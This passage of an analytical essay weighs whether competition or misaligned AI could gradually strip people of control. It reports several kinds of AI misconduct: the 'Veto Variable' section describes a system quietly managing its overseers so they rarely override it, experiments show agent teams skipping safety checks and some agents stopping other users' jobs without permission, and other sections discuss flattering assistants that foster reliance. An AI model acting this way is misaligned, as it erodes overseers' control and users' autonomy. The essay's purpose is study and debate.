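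The companies also give up little by staying silent. They lose some scientific credit, but they can still sell their models, and they depend on a secure internet as much as their customers do. Anthropic had no general objection to publishing such work. In July it had described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because the attacks didn't affect any system in use.

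Stopping the research would be a bigger sacrifice, and the record on it is less clear. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement announces no pause. VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several. If that is right, the US government can already hold back all the American companies at once, although it can't do the same to laboratories in China.

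### Two precedents from biology

Scientists have occasionally agreed to stop promising work. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. His decision could not prevent other laboratories from running similar experiments, so in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

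No one is known to have broken the moratorium, which lasted until February 1975. That month, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules requiring stronger containment for more dangerous work. Berg and a few others had changed what a whole field did, without a law or treaty.

The scientists who paused their work before Asilomar had several advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on public grants and on publishing their results, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium would have had trouble profiting from it. The delay was only about seven months, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Restraint became harder once laboratories were competing to develop one. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece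 of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. Asilomar is good evidence that a few respected people can start a general pause, but weaker evidence that a pause can survive commercial competition.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that restraint can fail even with a treaty. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, before any agreement required it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards began secretly expanding its own programme on a huge scale, much of it through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

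American restraint ended the American programme but not the Soviet one, so the Soviet programme counts as structural under the one-actor test. It also counts as structural when the test is applied to individual Soviet leaders, since it continued under Brezhnev, Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop, but by then the Soviet Union had dissolved.

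The United States could safely act alone because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A company that gave up its most advanced models would have no such substitute. Nixon's decision also failed to reassure the people it might have influenced. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, and that he changed his mind only after visiting their former weapons sites in late 1991. The convention provided for no inspections, so Soviet scientists spent nearly two decades competing with an American programme that had shut down.

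## Whether aligned AI systems could still produce a catastrophe

Rivalry between companies and between states would be less dangerous if every AI system did what its user wanted, so that a firm's system served the firm's owners and a government's system served the government. Some researchers think alignment in this sense would prevent most of the catastrophes that structural accounts describe. Others think people could still lose control, because each system would help its user compete.

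### The automated chief executive

In Critch's production web story, automated firms gradually push people out of the economy. Critch published it in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and Christiano asked in the comments why the firms stop benefiting their shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. If the AI foresaw a disaster, it would presumably tell the board.

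Critch answered with a story about an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly, and the members correct it when it has misjudged what they want. Then the board notices that these meetings are making the company slower than its rivals, and tells the system to act without checking in. The system might warn that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange a deal, partly because of antitrust law.

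Christiano called this system misaligned. If it keeps the board content from day to day while moving further from what the members really want, it is doing exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If a system has a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million in a row right is practically zero. But it would make only about a hundred mistakes in those million decisions, and the shareholders might hardly notice them. The shareholders would lose control only if the mistakes were very large or pushed in the same direction.

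The two men were partly arguing about what "aligned" means. Another participant suggested a more useful question, how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system was nearly aligned, and competition has prevented an easy correction. If it takes a large part of the effort spent on training, the system was badly misaligned from the start.

### What caution costs

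Christiano's second objection was about the size of the effect. Suppose that everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everybody earns the same return, the fall is closer to a third. At today's growth of roughly 3% a year, that would take about three centuries. AI could make it happen much sooner, but the person would still be thousands of times richer by then.

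In the earlier example of 100 companies, the five automated ones reached about 85% of the total because the others kept human staff. Christiano argues that a company can automate fully and still work for people. Suppose the other 95 also automated fully, but paid their owners enough to lower growth from 12% to 11.5%. After fifty years, the five that paid out nothing would have only about 6% of the total. If serving people instead cut growth to 6%, the five would have about 45%.

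Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a large early advantage. He imagined two countries that want to preserve those values. In the first, a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence in steps too small to alarm either country's leaders. The first country pulls ahead. By the time the second feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer suppress the group, so the second country encourages a similar group of its own.

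Christiano asked why such a group should win against people who care about human flourishing but also invest for the future. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy the ruthless group or invest in it, and that groups with simple, shared aims find it easier to cooperate. Christiano wanted a concrete case. He argued that if American widget makers gave their methods to Chinese ones, they would lose money and competition would drive them out of business, and he asked why the two industries would cooperate better than their governments. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other lower prices because both would gain. That may explain why automated firms would trade well with one another, but not why they would stop paying their owners.

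They also disagreed about whether anyone could arrange a truce. Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion on Christiano's side, pointed out that a few countries produce much of the world's output and have legal and physical power over their companies. These countries have invaded smaller ones over much less than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that an unrestrained race would kill them too. Shulman therefore thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, unless AI let small firms and countries match the great powers. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity died out, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

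Another participant retold Critch's story of automatic retaliation, this time with AI systems that mean well but bargain badly. Each system persuades its leaders, in good faith, that the threat will keep them safe. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand control to systems this incompetent, and expected that any AI powerful enough for the job could forecast the danger. His optimism therefore depends on the systems having good judgement as well as good intentions.

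How long caution delays a company also matters. In a later discussion of gradual disempowerment, a critic of the idea imagined two AI companies, only one of which cares whether people stay in control. The cautious company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If caution causes no delay, the cautious company wins half the time. If safety work delays it by a month, it wins only when it starts more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the safety work then succeeds half the time, people stay in control in one case out of six.

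That is a large loss, but the critic expected the company to suffer it only once, because aligned AI could then help align its successors. The critic's opponent expected the loss to recur. If every new generation of AI took another month of safety work, even a three-month lead would be gone after three generations.

### Whether the people in charge would lose control too

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised similar doubts about the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he concludes that the most convincing versions of their argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power rather than nobody.

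Davidson argues that even if people earned no wages, some would still own companies and other capital. If nobody pays AI systems, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax any surplus. AI might produce most culture, but people would have the money to buy it, so producers would still have to please them. Davidson expects wealth to become much more concentrated, but he sees no reason why humans should lose all of it.

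Davidson is also puzzled about how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them well in advance. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation later. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The figure shouldn't be given much weight, since he wrote it in rough notes after a couple of days with the paper.

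Kulveit replied that it depends on whom the AI systems are aligned with. He expects institutions to align them with the institution rather than with the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the monarch, who once had a lot of say in how it was spent and now has almost none. If a government's systems serve the government as a whole, officials may end up merely approving their decisions. If the systems serve one president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist that.

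A reader objected that the royal example looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual drift. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their powers partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the systems' goals. Kulveit's distinction explains how officials could lose influence while every system did its job, but he hasn't shown that they would let it happen.

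The replies were stronger on property. Kulveit pointed out that people own things only while the state enforces their rights. Another reply written on his behalf added that someone who loses their savings can recover if they can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Davidson and another commenter answered that such investment rules would shut out AI systems too, and so would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

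Another of the paper's authors thought that leaders might knowingly trade away the future, accepting a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI would do as it pleased. If enough people made such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. This author also expected safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would stop people from using safe methods even once they existed.

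If that is right, we can't tell from Davidson's two categories what causes the catastrophe. A disaster can depend on misaligned AI and still be structural, because competition explains why people deployed it. Power can also end up with a small elite that never tried to seize it, if markets stop rewarding everyone else. Davidson accepts that this could happen and that it differs from a coup. His objection is strongest against the claim that every human would lose power.

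He also wrote the strongest version of the opposing case that he could. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, while hundreds of smaller firms adapt the companies' systems for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they spend resources on worthless projects of their own when they can get away with it. To keep up, people have to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create. People then adopt beliefs that justify this, for example that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI deserves to replace humanity. They take warnings as personal attacks and prefer AI that plays down the problem.

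In this story the leaders can't agree to stop. Each country would need its AI to inspect the other's training data and code, but neither will allow that, because the inspecting AI might pass on secrets. Nobody expects to die, so the leaders also have only a weak selfish reason to make concessions.

Davidson then tried to tell the story assuming the alignment problem had been solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI, but they sell the flattering kind because customers prefer it, and eventually the companies believe their own excuses. As the catastrophe approaches, no AI system warns anyone. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Customers need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have good reasons to want an honest system for themselves.

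A system that flatters people who want flattery is obedient, but it can't give the warnings that Davidson and Shulman rely on. Their hopes depend on AI telling leaders what they don't want to hear, and on leaders listening. One person replied by asking why politicians so often appoint bad advisers today. Davidson conceded that advisers might fail to warn people about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been, but thought this less plausible if everyone was about to die.

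### A loss of control without competition

Humanity could also become comfortable and powerless even if there were only one AI system. *The Veto Variable* considers a system whose goal is human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat that goal. But the engineers and officials who can override the system may do so for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as fear of lawsuits. If they intervene with probability *v*, and each intervention reduces welfare by an average of *L*, the expected loss is *vL*. The system can reduce this loss without injuring anyone, by making itself indispensable or by influencing the people who might intervene.

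A goal that adds up everyone's welfare gives the system little reason to hold back from managing its overseers, because they are so few. Suppose it looks after eight billion people, of whom 10,000 can override it. If managing those 10,000 raised total welfare by 0.01%, the gain would equal the entire welfare of 800,000 people, which would outweigh the overseers' loss even if they lost all of their own welfare. The overseers would still formally have the power to override the system, but they would hardly ever use it.

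The argument requires a system that is very confident in its own judgment. If the system expected its overseers to catch its mistakes, it would have reason to keep them independent. It would also avoid influencing them if its goal ruled out manipulating anybody, or if living under an unaccountable power made the whole population worse off. And if the overseers were already very unlikely to intervene, influencing them might not be worth the effort. Researchers don't know how common such confident systems would be.

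The outcome would look much like the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But by the one-actor test the cause here is agential, because a system that doubted itself would have left people in charge. We couldn't tell from the end state alone whether competition or a single system had caused it. We would need to know what would have happened if that system had behaved differently, especially whether others would have taken its place.

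Whether this system counts as aligned is debatable. It gives people the welfare they asked for, but most of them presumably also wanted to be able to change their minds.

### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether models that behave well alone also behave well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy managed the project, and the other eight each programmed one part. The researchers repeated most set-ups about thirty times.

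In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget. In a second task, recommending news articles, they had to choose between popularity and avoiding misinformation.

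| Claude model | Team's safety shortfall, sepsis (percentage points) | Team's safety shortfall, news (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

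Much of the sepsis shortfall seems to come from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people or agents who would prevent a harm if they were alone fail to do so in a group. Critch and Stuart Russell had already listed this as the first type of risk in a 2023 taxonomy, as Collins notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and found that, with Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to try to fix them. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average shortfall across the models fell from 24 percentage points to 4. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the shortfall only for Opus 4.7.

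Letting the agents chat or review one another's work didn't reliably help. Naming one of the eight programmers as safety lead helped more. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's safety score by 26 points on average. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Only the combination reliably brought teams up to the standard of a single agent.

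The two tests give different answers about the original failure. One programmer could have saved many of the simulated patients by running the finished program and repairing it, so the failure was agential by one test. But all eight programmers were copies of the same model, so swapping them would have changed nothing, which makes the failure structural by the other. The safety lead was another copy with a different job. A change in the team's structure had created a decision-maker who felt responsible for solving the whole problem, or at least acted that way.

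The agents in that study shared one goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents working for different users who needed the same scarce resource, which is closer to an economy. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of separate agents, which could send one another messages, with one coordinator serving everybody. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings:

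| Setting | What counts as success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Fully booked clinic, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

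The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did. These differences would matter to users, but every model's clinic team still did worse than its coordinator when the facts were scattered. Changing the model didn't remove that problem, which gives some support to a structural explanation.

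But better individual behaviour could remove it in some cases. When the clinic team failed to book a patient, at least one Opus 5 agent usually had all the facts about that patient. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what it heard, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

Leaders improved results in the computing task, but giving one assistant sole control of the final booking barely improved on trying again. The assistants failed because they often completed an order before reading a message about it. When the software made Opus 5 agents read their messages first, they succeeded in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they only tried again.

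Two other experiments distinguish more clearly between a group's behavior and its members' behavior. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight of their requests, but left some capacity unused. The researchers then gave the agents numbers to use in choosing. In two of the models, agents picked each service about equally often whether their group shared one number or each member had a different one. But groups with different numbers wasted less capacity, because their members didn't all do the same thing at once.

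*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem in a traffic game. Agents that received the same warning about other drivers kept avoiding a road that would have been quicker. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under an hour, but none of the agents did. Each agent's choice was reasonable if the others were going to take that road, but the agents were so alike that they avoided it together.

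These results apply only partly to whole economies. They show that agents which behave well alone can do badly together, and Christiano had already agreed that alignment doesn't automatically make a system good at bargaining. But the experiments leave out the competitive pressure in Critch's story. A team that stopped to check its work didn't lose customers to one that hadn't, and nobody copied the teams that skipped the checks. Researchers could test Critch's argument more directly by letting teams compete for work over many rounds and measuring whether teams shrink if they keep checking their work.

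The remedies may also be harder to apply outside the laboratory. Srinivasan and colleagues could create a safety lead by changing the project manager's instructions. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no such leader, and nobody has that kind of authority over all the world's firms and governments.

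## Whether people are losing influence and can win it back

We need evidence from real economies and governments, not just laboratory experiments, to see whether competition is already pushing people aside. If the structural account is right, people's influence should be measurably shrinking, and their efforts to stop the loss should achieve little because anyone who holds back falls behind.

### Wages and spending

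Kulveit and colleagues rely on two American figures, labour's share of GDP (about 60%) and consumer spending's share (about 70%). Labour's share looks different in newer data, but consumer spending's has not changed much.

Workers received 52.8% of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is down from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the 49.6% figure from the Commerce Department. It puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of national income.

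The 60% and 49.6% figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall from one to the other. Kulveit and colleagues took theirs from the Penn World Table, a database for comparing countries, and the Commerce Department's figure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their businesses. But the Bureau's own series has fallen by about 11 percentage points in 26 years, which is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' description of labour's share as "remarkably stable".

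Labour's share of income began falling long before people used chatbots at work, so AI can't explain most of the decline. GDN Online links the long fall to weaker unions and globalisation. Some economists who spoke to S&P Global (2026) think AI has been a leading cause since the pandemic, partly because companies are spending so much on data centres and the returns go mainly to shareholders. That would lower labour's share even if AI hadn't replaced any workers. But this is still their opinion, because nobody has yet separated AI's effect from that of the other causes.

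Labour's share of GDP can fall while workers get richer. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the latest drop to output growing faster than wages. The share fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the next, which required total output to grow only about 1.7% more than total pay. At that pace, labour's share would reach zero in about 15 years. At the average pace since 2000, it would take about 125 years. One quarter is a poor guide to the future, but the two estimates are so far apart that we can't learn much from the data about how long people have to respond.

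The money that workers no longer get still goes to people. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter, and human shareholders own most companies. So the figures fit the fear that a few people will gain power over the rest at least as well as the fear that everyone will lose power.

Consumer spending has held up better. It made up 67.8% of American GDP in early 2024, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's more recent *Personal Consumption Expenditures* data are in dollars rather than as a share of GDP, but they show consumers spending 6.1% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation. The fall in labour's share has not yet stopped Americans from buying things, perhaps because many also have savings, pensions or dividends.

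Consumer spending as a share of GDP is a poor measure of influence. In FRED's annual figures, it reached 81.8% in 1932, during the Great Depression, because businesses had cut investment sharply, not because consumers had become more powerful. By 1942 it was below 54% because the government was buying weapons. The share also doesn't show who is spending. If rich households bought more and everybody else bought less, it could stay the same while most people lost their influence over what firms produce.

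Rising wages wouldn't refute the structural account either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If the real economy behaves like this, we won't see a warning in wages until it is nearly too late. The model may be right, but it makes the account harder to test, since both rising and falling wages are compatible with it.

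### Fewer jobs for the young

Drago and Laine expected companies to stop hiring junior staff before replacing anybody else. Three 2026 studies relevant to this prediction differ on whether AI is responsible for young people's difficulties.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

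These two results may be more alike than they look. Suppose a company has 100 employees and normally replaces the ten who leave each year. If it hires only eight one year, its hiring falls by 20% but its workforce by only 2%. Young people looking for a first job would notice the change long before it showed in the size of the workforce.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Young Canadians also had trouble finding work in jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring falls in jobs that AI can't do, something else, such as a weak economy, must be at least partly responsible.

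The American and French studies allow for general economic trouble by comparing exposed jobs with others, but exposed jobs can differ in other ways. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back afterwards even without AI. The Canadian result doesn't rule out an effect in the United States, where firms may have adopted AI sooner, but it is a reason not to blame AI for every graduate who can't find a job.

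Even if AI is the reason firms are hiring fewer juniors, the pressure might come from managers' expectations rather than from competition. If managers are wrong about what AI can do, they will have to start hiring again. If they are right, a manager who keeps hiring juniors will have higher costs than rivals, and the cause will be structural by the replacement test. Researchers could tell these cases apart by tracking whether firms that kept hiring juniors lose business.

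### Letting an assistant decide

People can also give up influence by letting AI do their thinking. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had written *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause these things. They used a Claude model to rate that potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe", and looked separately for signs that the harm had actually happened.

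| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically relies on the assistant's moral verdicts | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

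One sign of harm was that people immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret following advice don't go back to tell the assistant.

Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day of the kind in the table's first row alone. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

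The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift toward personal topics explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. Signs of actual harm fell again toward the end of the period.

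Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. If developers trained their models only to please users, or if users moved to whichever assistant agreed with them most, such conversations could become more common without anybody intending it. But the researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible replies during training, and picking the highest-scoring replies didn't substantially change the share of disempowering ones. In this test, the developer's training method didn't pass on its users' apparent preference, which suggests that a developer has some choice about whether to pass it on.

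Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance could build up. Let *ε* be the chance that a person does what the assistant advises. After each exchange it changes to

*ε*′ = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

*η* measures how strongly the assistant's messages encourage reliance, and *δ* measures how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05, a person who starts out ignoring the advice follows it about 54% of the time after ten exchanges and eventually about 67% of the time. If the assistant encourages reliance half as strongly, the long-run figure is 50%.

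Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still be sure of achieving if the advice turned bad. By this measure, someone who usually follows good advice has already lost power, even if everything is going well. The model probably overstates the danger, because it leaves out people who think about the advice and make a different plan.

In the model, a developer could also remove an assistant's incentive to encourage reliance by limiting how long the assistant remembers a user. In one of Oberman's examples, an assistant that earns approval in each exchange gains by encouraging reliance in sessions of sixteen exchanges but not in sessions of fifteen. However, if users preferred an assistant with a longer memory, the developer might lose them to a rival.

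### Why this isn't yet lost control

Employment by itself is a poor measure of how much control people have. A pensioner without a job can vote, own a house and take the government to court, while a factory worker in a dictatorship has almost no say in how the country is run. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will stop listening to any of their citizens once they no longer need people's work, and we can't tell from the number of jobs whether that has begun.

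People can also follow advice without permanently losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people who rely on GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars without becoming less able to go where they want. Patients who follow their doctors' advice can still change doctors. The paper distinguishes its subject from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

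A better measure would track who makes important decisions and whether people can reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting the major corporate decisions AI systems make and the money they spend without supervision. They would also measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, to help distinguish a loss of influence to machines from a loss to shareholders. For governments, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policy and the security forces, and whether voting still changes what the state does.

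*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) comes closer to measuring delegated decisions. Stein collected 177,436 public tools that let AI agents work with other software. Some only read or analyse information, while others act, such as by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. The tools that act accounted for 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance in how they were built also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

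People are clearly letting AI do more, but Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anybody checked the results. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, and a programmer can usually undo an edit. Stein describes the structural risks of AI agents as "mostly theoretical" so far.

Suppose two government offices each let AI decide 65% of benefit claims. In one, officials overturn some of the decisions and could process the claims themselves if the system failed. In the other, nobody has overturned a decision for a year, and the people who knew how to process claims have left. The share of automated decisions is the same in both offices, so it doesn't show whether officials could take back control. Counting overturned decisions wouldn't be enough either, because a very accurate system needs few corrections. An auditor could instead slip in some wrong decisions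 to see whether officials catch them, or switch the system off for a day to see what still works. Repeating these tests over several years in many offices would show whether people were losing control.

### Would people let it happen?

If people started to lose control, they might notice and fight back. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of a gradual loss of control leave this out. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe feedback that makes the loss worse, such as companies using AI profits to lobby for more automation. Jedlička finds no feedback in their scenarios that slows the loss, and thinks this makes society look passive.

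He expects people to respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Voters who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management may still demand limits on AI. Shared beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI.

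Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and social security than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies. People who depend on AI for their income might defend it against those who have lost work or freedom because of it. He calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity", a break in the course of society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. It could happen before such AI exists.

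These precedents show that resistance is likely, but not that it will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. The Hollywood writers did win limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed them to write scripts, an advantage that Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose.

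Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the means of resistance weaken too. Besides making strikes less effective, AI could help a government predict protests and break them up before they grow. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people would organise, but they do give reasons to think organising will get harder.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Suppose people's bargaining power shrinks by 10% a year, they start to organise once they have lost a fifth of it, and they can force a change only while they still have at least half. They would have about four and a half years to succeed. If their power shrinks by 20% a year, they would have about two. Early alarm, even if exaggerated, would give them more time by getting them to organise sooner.

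In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) give a reason to expect more time. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with checkable answers and how well it does open-ended ones. Running a company or a ministry is largely open-ended work, so AI might prove theorems for years before an organisation could safely hand its management over to it.

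Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the figure is probably below 10%. Even where people can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, a hospital may need years to change who is responsible for what. The French finding that hiring changed before headcount did also suggests that organisations adjust slowly.

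According to the structural account, slow organisations will eventually lose out to faster competitors, so their slowness doesn't refute it. A bank that takes ten years to automate is safe if its rivals take ten years too, but not if a new competitor starts out fully automated. Parliaments and regulators may be just as slow to respond. Kapoor and colleagues therefore urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

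### The political response in 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026). The bill hasn't become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

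On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). A victory would restrain all five companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others, but it would not stop developers in China.

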